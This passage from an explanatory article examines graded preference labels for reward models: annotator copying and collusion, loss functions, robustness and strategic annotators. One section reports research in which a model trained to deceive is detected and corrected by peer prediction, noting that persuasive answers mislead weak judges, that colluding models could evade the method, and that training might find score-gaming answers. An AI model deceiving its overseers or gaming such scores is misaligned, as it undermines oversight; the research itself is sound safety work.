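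At most a fifth of the simulated annotators copied a model, so a copier's peers were mostly real people. If most annotators copied GPT-4, the figures of 0.256 and 0.225 imply that copying would pay more than careful work, even after the adjustment. An 85% success rate is also too low to justify dismissing annotators, because a real annotator would score below a cheater about one time in seven.

The requester also has to guess which model annotators copy from. When the guess is wrong, copied answers can keep much of their relation to human answers. The paper suggests calculating the score once for each likely model and basing payment on the lowest score. If every cheater used a different model, their answers would agree less and older methods would catch them more easily.

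Where models judge better than people, the method may reward annotators for shared mistakes, such as overrating confident prose. Those mistakes could be what the annotators' answers still have in common after accounting for the model's answer.

### Annotators who are shown a suggestion

Annotators can copy an answer without cheating, since some requesters show them a model's answer and ask them to review it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels in an experiment with 410 annotators from Prolific. In the main part, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose from 20 themes. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's choices either as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

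| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Annotators who saw the suggestions didn't finish faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they don't seem to have stopped reading. One theme, that people based their vaccine decisions on data, appeared 4 times without suggestions and 19 times with them.

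When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the unassisted labels, it got 0.47 on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. It got 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who evaluated a model against the second kind of label would count its influence on annotators as accuracy.

The task involved themes instead of comparisons, and experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. But the result is a problem for any peer score. These annotators agreed more with each other because they had all seen the same suggestion, so paying for agreement would have rewarded them for following it. The adjusted rule would have paid them less, though many were doing what the requester had asked. A requester who wants independent judgments should collect them before showing any suggestion.

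### Agreeing on a grade

Annotators can collude on preference strengths as easily as on a choice between two answers. For example, they could mark the longer response "much better" if it is at least twice as long and "slightly better" otherwise. Their reports would vary across comparisons and use the whole scale, so the data would look normal. If the four grades were equally common, each colluder would earn 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 points under the bonus-penalty rule, compared with 0.5 for a choice between two answers. Honest annotators earned 0.16 in the earlier example of a four-step scale. Correlated agreement narrows the gap. When it counts neighboring grades as matches, colluders earn 0.5 and honest annotators earn 0.20. But if the requester learned which grades match from the colluders' own reports, only identical grades would count, and colluders would earn 0.75 again.

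Confidence reports have a similar weakness. When a quadratic rule scores reports against a peer's choice, people who all follow the same low-effort signal can predict each other perfectly and earn the full prize by claiming certainty. Surrogate scoring may not help, because three annotators who copy the same model always agree. If the model picks one side more often than the other, the requester will conclude that none of the three makes mistakes.

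In a milder kind of collusion, the one in that four-step example, annotators choose the side honestly but always mark "slightly better". They don't have to judge strength, they lose no pay even under correlated agreement, and they pass gold questions that check only the side. Swapping "slightly better" and "much better", the graded version of swapping labels, would also lose them no pay there and would pass the same questions.

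An annotator could easily choose the side honestly and let a language model decide between "slightly" and "much". Each report would then mix the annotator's own view with a copied one. This isn't a naive strategy, so the guarantee that held up in the tests doesn't cover it. The best defense is the gold comparisons described earlier, in which the developer's staff price each improvement. These will catch an annotator who copies the strength only if they include some on which the staff and the model disagree.

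## How reward models use graded labels

Each method of training a reward model on graded labels assumes that the labels measure a particular quantity. An annotator who honestly reports a different quantity can distort the rewards as badly as one who lies.

### Six ways to use a grade

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, which is a penalty for predicting the annotators' answers badly. Let A be the response the annotator chose, B the other response, and d the reward of A minus the reward of B. The Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A is then σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d). Without grades, the loss is −ln σ(d). The table shows six ways to add a grade.

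| Use of the grade | Loss | Quantity it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Soft target q | −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d)) | Population share |
| Margin m | −ln σ(d − m) | Preference strength |
| Example weight w | −w ln σ(d) | Confidence |
| Ordinal category between cutoffs a and b | −ln[σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)] | Preference strength, in ordered steps |
| Regression on a reported difference s | (d − s)² | Preference strength, in units that add up |
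| Ranking by strength | given below | The order of preference strengths |

The soft-target loss is lowest when σ(d) equals q, so a population share of 0.8 produces a gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. This loss is unsuitable for confidence, because an annotator who is 55% sure which of two drug doses is safe would produce a gap of 0.20, and the reward model would score a safe dose and a dangerous one almost equally. It is also unsuitable for preference strength, because the developer has to invent a probability for "much better". Choosing 0.90 gives a gap of 2.20, and choosing 0.99 gives 4.60.

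A margin m makes training push the gap d up harder and for longer, but it doesn't set a target for the gap, because the loss keeps falling as d grows. The gradient is proportional to σ(m − d), which at a gap of 1 is 0.27 without a margin and 0.88 with a margin of 3. When annotators disagree, the margin inflates the gap. If 80% choose A and everyone's answer has a margin of 1, the fitted gap is 2.15 instead of 1.39. A developer who sets margins from annotators' confidence will also create a large gap for a spelling correction, since everyone is sure about it.

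Weighting an example works like adding votes. Suppose six annotators choose A with weight 1 and four choose B with weight 3. The weighted vote is 12 to 6 for B, and the fitted gap is −0.69 instead of +0.41. Weighting by confidence makes sense because an unsure choice is weaker evidence. Weighting by preference strength makes training prioritize the improvements that matter most, which the developer may well want. But it doesn't make the gap proportional to the strength. When all the annotators choose A, the loss pushes the gap upward without limit, whatever the weights are.

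Ordinal categories do limit the gap. Suppose a four-step scale has cutoffs at −2, 0 and 2. If everybody marks "A slightly better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, so a spelling correction can win every vote and still raise the reward only slightly. However, the method assumes annotators use the same cutoffs, and the spacing of the cutoffs reflects how noisy their answers are rather than how much each step matters. The gap can also be wrong if some annotators mark "slightly better" when they mean "I'm not sure".

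Whitfill and Slocum used regression to fit rewards to sums of money. Regression is the only one of the six losses that treats the reported size of a difference as its true size, so misuse of the scale harms it most. If annotators report their confidence instead of the size of the difference, the spelling correction and the medical correction both get a reward gap of 0.98.

### What a ten-point error does to the rewards

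Danz and colleagues found that people who saw payoff numbers often moved their reports toward 50%. Using such reports as soft targets shrinks the reward gap that the model learns between two responses. For example, if 80% of annotators would choose A but the report is 70%, the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.85, a 39% drop.

In the table, each report is a third of the way from the true share to 50%. This shrinks large reward gaps by a larger percentage than small ones. If every gap shrank by the same percentage, such as 39%, the developer could correct them all by multiplying the rewards by a constant.

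| True share | Report | Gap from the true share | Gap from the report | Portion of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 66% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 61% |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 3.89 | 1.52 | 39% |

The errors carry over to the language model. Developers usually train it to maximize reward minus a penalty, which is β times its divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(d/β), where d is the reward gap between them. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 16, while a gap of 0.85 multiplies them by only 5.4.

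A developer can correct a consistent bias by collecting many votes on each of a few hundred comparisons. If A receives an average of 80% of the votes on comparisons where annotators report 0.7, the developer can replace 0.7 with 0.8 before training. This works only while annotators keep misreporting in the same way.

### What developers have done

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes the best-known use of a margin. Annotators marked the chosen response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure", and stronger ratings got larger margins. The lowest rating therefore covered both tiny preferences and uncertainty about possibly large ones. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs that were far apart, and a larger margin improved accuracy on those pairs further. It also pushed the rewards toward two extremes,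 as expected from the loss, which makes the size of the gap between two rewards a poor measure of preference strength.

According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), the UltraRM reward model also used a margin, while Lee and colleagues used preference probabilities as soft targets. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested both methods on comparisons with strong preferences, using calculated strengths instead of asking annotators for them. A margin alone improved results only slightly, because the differences were already large. Soft targets stopped the training loss from falling too fast, and combining the two methods worked especially well. Adding a margin to all the data also helped.

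Meta removed the margin in Llama 3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the team saw diminishing improvements as it scaled up. A larger model trained on more comparisons may infer much of the information the margin provided from similar pairs.

NVIDIA has continued to collect preference strengths. Its 2025 dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, averages several annotators' answers on a six-step scale and rounds the result. Answers of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same label as three answers of 2, so the label keeps some information about strength but doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed.

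### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank*, published in December 2025, assumes less about the grades than the other methods do. It uses only the order of the strengths, and only among comparisons where that order is likely to be meaningful, such as those judged by the same annotator.

Suppose an annotator chose a response in each of three comparisons, and some signal ranks these preferences from strongest to weakest. If the reward gaps in favor of the chosen responses are d1, d2 and d3, the model gives this ranking the probability

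e^d1 / (e^d1 + e^d2 + e^d3 + 1) × e^d2 / (e^d2 + e^d3 + 1) × e^d3 / (e^d3 + 1)

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always ranks last, so training pushes every real gap above zero. Gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 give the ranking a probability of 0.16. The same gaps in reverse order give it 0.04, although the ordinary loss is the same in both cases. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a developer can mix graded and ungraded labels.

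The loss depends only on the order of the strengths, so it stays the same if an annotator doubles every strength, reports its square root, or consistently shifts it toward the middle of the scale. But the order alone can't show that a medical correction is worth 200 spelling corrections rather than 14.

The researchers first tested the method in simulations with 50 comparisons from five annotators. They used response time as the signal, since people often decide faster when one option is much better. In the version shown in the table, about 8% of choices were wrong. The correlation is between the true and predicted sizes of the reward gaps, ignoring which response was better.

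| Method | Correlation, annotators' speeds differ | Accuracy of choices, speeds differ | Correlation, same speed | Accuracy of choices, same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.53 | 76.9% | 0.50 | 76.0% |
| Regression on response time | 0.24 | 64.8% | 0.69 | 81.8% |
| *ResponseRank*, one ranking for everyone | 0.38 | 71.0% | 0.64 | 80.6% |
| *ResponseRank*, separate rankings | 0.68 | 80.8% | 0.66 | 80.7% |

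Regression did slightly better than ranking when the researchers gave it the exact link between time and strength and all annotators worked at the same speed. When speeds differed, regression did worse than ignoring the times. Putting all the annotators in one ranking also did worse than ignoring the times, although the paper's main text describes it as slightly better.

The test on real data was less favorable to response times. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, four annotators judged each pair and marked their preference "slight" or "clear". The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model 30 times for each signal, using one randomly chosen annotator's choice per comparison. They tested it on two versions of RewardBench, which measures how well reward models score better responses above worse ones.

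| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% | 78.4% |
| Random order | 47.7% | 76.3% |
| Response time | 47.2% | 74.0% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% | 80.0% |

Ordering by response time was no better than random ordering. The researchers suggest that the recorded time was too long to be informative because it included writing justifications and answering other questions. Recorded time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.05 with annotator agreement. The researchers also note that fast annotators may be careless. An annotator who skips the reading would then appear to have strong preferences.

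The grades annotators deliberately gave improved the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant. One reason is that the scale had only two steps. The ranking needs comparisons with different grades, and a third of the comparisons had no differently graded one to pair with. The signal that clearly helped was agreement, which combines the vote split with how many annotators marked "clear". Agreement mostly measures what share of people prefer a response, so this result is weak evidence for collecting preference strengths.

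The researchers also used the agreement scores as soft targets in the ordinary loss. This improved the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points, compared with 3.0 for ranking by the same scores. Soft targets based on the annotators' average preference lowered it by 0.4 points. Neither soft-target result was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that soft labels can be hard to use effectively. Part of the problem may be converting agreement scores into targets, which ranking doesn't require. If all four annotators slightly prefer A, the agreement score is 0.5 and the soft target is 0.75, even though 100% of them chose A.

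### Disagreement and ordinal ratings

A soft target records that annotators disagreed, but the Bradley–Terry loss can respond only by shrinking the gap. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead give each response both an average reward r and a spread s. The probability that someone prefers A is

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine both numbers. A gap of 1 with a combined spread of 4 gives a share of 60%, and so does a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1.

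Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels for each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the low threshold and 50% above the high one, its average score is 1 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. These labels would let annotators express a divided opinion about a poem without implying that it is mediocre.

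In practice, external reward models and language-model judges supplied the extra labels. The proof assumes that these labels reflect the same range of opinion as the votes, but a single model's score contains no disagreement between people. Fang and colleagues report that this method produced better reward models and better language-model training than the other methods they tried, on four datasets with split votes, including HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

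*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every step on a rating scale. On a three-step scale, suppose the chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that the chosen response gets the higher rating is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63

and the loss is −ln 0.63. A response that divides people can have high probabilities at both ends of the scale, which a single average and spread can't represent well. The model learns from ordinary choices, plus labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" where these are available.

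The paper reports that its method beats earlier reward models by 2.9 to 7.4 percentage points on four benchmarks. These figures match the gaps between its best version, at 74.2%, and the strongest and weakest public models in its comparison. The models differ in size and training data, so much of the gap may not come from the loss. Adding the quality labels comes closer to testing graded feedback, and it changed the average by −0.3 to +0.7 points, or by +0.3 to +1.0 when the researchers left out the benchmark they considered contaminated.

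### How much error the methods tolerate

If an annotator reports a preference probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the effect depends on how the reward model uses the label. A model trained on the report as a soft target learns a reward gap between the two responses that is 39% smaller. If each example is weighted by 2q − 1, where q is the reported probability, the weight falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which matters only where comparisons conflict. If the labels are used only to rank comparisons by preference strength, the ranking doesn't change unless the error moves one comparison past another.

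Random errors do harm rankings. Shuffling half of the agreement scores made *ResponseRank* perform worse than ordinary Bradley–Terry. Ranking only two comparisons at a time made it much more robust but reduced its improvement with clean data. Missing scores did less damage than wrong ones, and the advantage on RewardBench 2 disappeared only when about 75% were missing. A developer who doubts some grades is therefore better off deleting those grades and keeping the choices.

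Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, tried to make soft targets more tolerant of error. Their version of DPO moves each target q against whatever the model currently favors, by up to

√(ρ × q × (1 − q))

where ρ sets the amount of caution. With ρ at 0.03, a model that favors A trains on 0.73 instead of 0.8, which reduces the target gap from 1.39 to 1.00. The method thus does on purpose what center-biased annotators do by accident. If the annotators had already reported 0.7, it would train on 0.62, and the gap would fall to 0.49.

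Kim and colleagues tested the method by treating a reward model's probabilities as the truth and mixing in reversed preferences. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses.

| Training method | No reversal | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| An earlier robust method | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
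| Kim and colleagues' method, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |

The new method did better only when 60% of the preferences were reversed. At that level, a true preference probability of 0.8 becomes 0.44, so the wrong response is labeled as better more often than the right one, and a cautious method does better because it learns less from the labels. A vendor with labels that bad should collect new ones.

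Kim and colleagues describe getting soft targets from a model judge by asking it the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers, by asking for a number, or by reading the probabilities it assigns to each answer. In a public health application, they asked GPT-4o mini to judge each pair ten times. The fraction of verdicts favoring one item measures how repeatable the model's verdict is. It would be a good estimate of the share of people who prefer that item only if the judge varied between attempts the way people differ from each other, which seems unlikely.

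### Graded labels or more choices

Grades could in principle save a lot of money. If 80% of annotators would choose A, an estimate of that share from 16 votes has a standard error of ten percentage points. One unbiased forecast of the share with a typical error of ten points is equally informative, and it takes little longer to give than one vote. But collecting more forecasts doesn't remove a shared bias. If everyone understates the share by ten points, the average of a thousand forecasts is still ten points too low, so it is no more accurate than an estimate from about 16 votes.

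Reward models also learn from similar comparisons, so a developer could spend the money for grades on choices between new pairs instead. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators took 6–10% longer to name a sum than to choose. If a grade therefore adds 10% to the cost of a comparison, grading 90% of the data costs roughly as much as collecting ordinary choices on all of it. In *ResponseRank*, ranking by stated strength with 90% of the data scored 51.8% on RewardBench 2, while ordinary choices with all of the data scored 52.6%. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether the grades helped or hurt.

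Annotator agreement is much worse value if the developer has to pay for the extra votes. *ResponseRank* matched the ordinary reward model with about 30% fewer comparisons, but each comparison needed four annotators, so it took about 2.8 times as many judgments. When trained on only 30% of the comparisons, which still took 1.2 times as many judgments as the full ordinary dataset, it scored only 41.2%. A developer who can easily generate new pairs should usually do that before asking four people about the same pair.

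These annotators graded on a coarse scale, and no scoring rule rewarded them for accuracy. Nobody seems to have compared honest, calibrated grades with a larger number of ungraded choices on the same budget. That budget would also have to cover the bonus for accuracy.

### A small model's confidence as a substitute

Developers can also get confidence scores from a model instead of from annotators. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small language model on 30% of a dataset's human choices and had it judge the remaining comparisons. They then trained a larger model on the small model's choices. If the small model gave its preferred response a probability q, that comparison got a weight of 2q − 1, which ranges from 0 when q is 0.5 to 1 when q is 1.

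The table compares this with training on 100% of the human choices. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above the answer it gave before preference training.

| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human choices | OPT-1.3B, weighted model choices | Qwen2.5-7B, all human choices | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted model choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
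| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The method won in seven of the eight cases. In another test, it used only 20% of the human choices and won by 70.3% to 69.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.6-point difference is weak evidence.

The small models matched the human choices only about 65% of the time. They may still have been useful because a model that learns from thousands of choices averages out individual mistakes. But a reward model judged the results, and it may favor the same features as the small models do. Each larger model was also compared with its own starting point, and the starting points differed because each model first learned to imitate the responses that its annotator, human or model, had chosen. A higher win rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean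 better answers.

Confidence weighting itself seems to help. Weights between 0 and 1 averaged 72.7% on three of the datasets, compared with 69.4% for weights between 0.5 and 1. Weighting all the comparisons also did better than keeping only the 30% with the highest confidence.

The study compares model confidence with ungraded human choices, so it doesn't show that model confidence is better than honest human grades. Model confidence also inherits the problems of the human data. If the original annotators always picked the longer response, the small model would learn to do so with high confidence, and the weights would spread that bias to the rest of the dataset. A spelling correction also gets nearly full weight when the model's confidence in it is high, just as it would from a confident person.

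### Scoring language models by peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction on models instead of annotators. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The second model earns

ln(probability after) − ln(probability before)

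It earns 0.92 if its answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, and loses 0.69 if a misleading answer lowers the probability from 20% to 10%. The expert needs to know only how one answer bears on another, not which answer is right.

In the main training experiment, four copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a pool of about 37,000. A model with only 135 million parameters served as the expert. Qiu and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model, which they had previously trained to give deceptive answers, on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The training used the graded scores only to pick the winner and loser in each pair. DPO restored most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed, and it worked better than asking a seven-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

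Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5–20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. A persuasive answer can mislead a weak judge, but it gets a good peer score only if it helps predict the other models' answers.

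That protection depends on how the other models answer. Three of the four Llama copies in the training experiment had no instructions to deceive, so honest answers best predicted the other models' answers. If most of the models had told the same lie or made the same mistake, their answers would also have predicted each other very well. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a model that deceives alone, and they leave collusion for further research.

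One of the theorems allows the models to have different expectations, but it requires a large and varied group. Suppose there are four possible answers, the theorem's two measures of variation add up to 2, and the developer wants 95% certainty that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The formula then requires about 1,500 answering models and the same number of experts, far more than the experiments used.

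Peer prediction may suit models better than people in one respect. Annotators often ignore a difference of a fraction of a cent, but training can respond to very small differences in score. For the same reason, training could also lead a model to a pattern of uninformative answers that scores well and that human annotators would miss. The questions in these experiments had right answers, so the results don't show that the method can measure preferences between two good poems.

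### Annotators who want to influence the model

The payment rules assume that annotators care only about money and effort. Some also care how the model behaves, and graded labels give them a way to influence it. Under a soft target, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8 raises the reward gap from 1.39 to 2.20. Under the 20-cent quadratic bonus described earlier, this exaggeration costs the annotator a fifth of a cent on a gold question and nothing on an ordinary one.

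Averaging the reports doesn't stop annotators from exaggerating. Suppose two annotators report 0.4 and 0.5, and a third believes the right figure is 0.7. If the third reports 0.7, the average is 0.53. If the third reports 1, the average is 0.63, which is closer to 0.7. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, compare this exaggeration to that of people who rate everything 0 or 10, and of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast.

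They propose giving influence to annotators who turn out to be right. After each round, the developer learns which responses customers actually preferred and multiplies each annotator's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error)

where α sets how fast the weights change. The squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an annotator who wants to keep as much weight as possible should report honestly. With five annotators and 100 weekly rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. An annotator who is always 80% sure and calibrated would end up with about three times the weight of one who always answers 0.5.

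The rule needs a customer's verdict on each comparison, which makes every comparison a kind of gold question. It also assumes that annotators want weight for its own sake. An annotator who cares about one political topic could build up weight by honestly judging code and poems, then use it by exaggerating on that topic. Hao and Duan tested the rule only on randomly generated preferences.

Taking the median is a simpler defense against annotators who want to move the result. In the example above, the median is 0.5 whether the third annotator reports 0.7 or 1. The median fails when annotators want to look typical. In Hao and Duan's model, each annotator wants the developer to use their own report, so they all converge on the same arbitrary number.

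Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that annotators can gain too much influence over a reward model even when they only choose between A and B. If an annotator picks the more formal response every time instead of 60% of the time, the reward model learns a much stronger preference for formality. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method, a single strategic annotator can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that annotator, really cares about.

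They also prove a limit on any method that never rewards misreporting. With k annotators, its worst-case result is at most 1/k as good for the group as the best possible model, or 2% as good with fifty annotators. The proof builds on a classic theorem that a voting rule that never rewards misreporting must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The result covers methods without payments, and most real cases should be much less severe than the worst one.

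One method fits a separate reward function for each annotator and takes the median across annotators for each feature of a response. Annotators then gain almost nothing by exaggerating, if there is enough data on each of them and the language model can vary each feature independently, for example by making a response more formal without making it longer.

Using the median rating keeps annotators from gaining by exaggerating, but it also discards honest information about preference strength. Suppose two annotators slightly like a feature and value it at 1, while a third finds it very harmful and values it at −10. A developer using the average, −2.7, would train the model to avoid the feature, while one using the median, 1, would encourage it. The third annotator can't change the median by claiming −100, but an honest −10 also has no more effect than −1.
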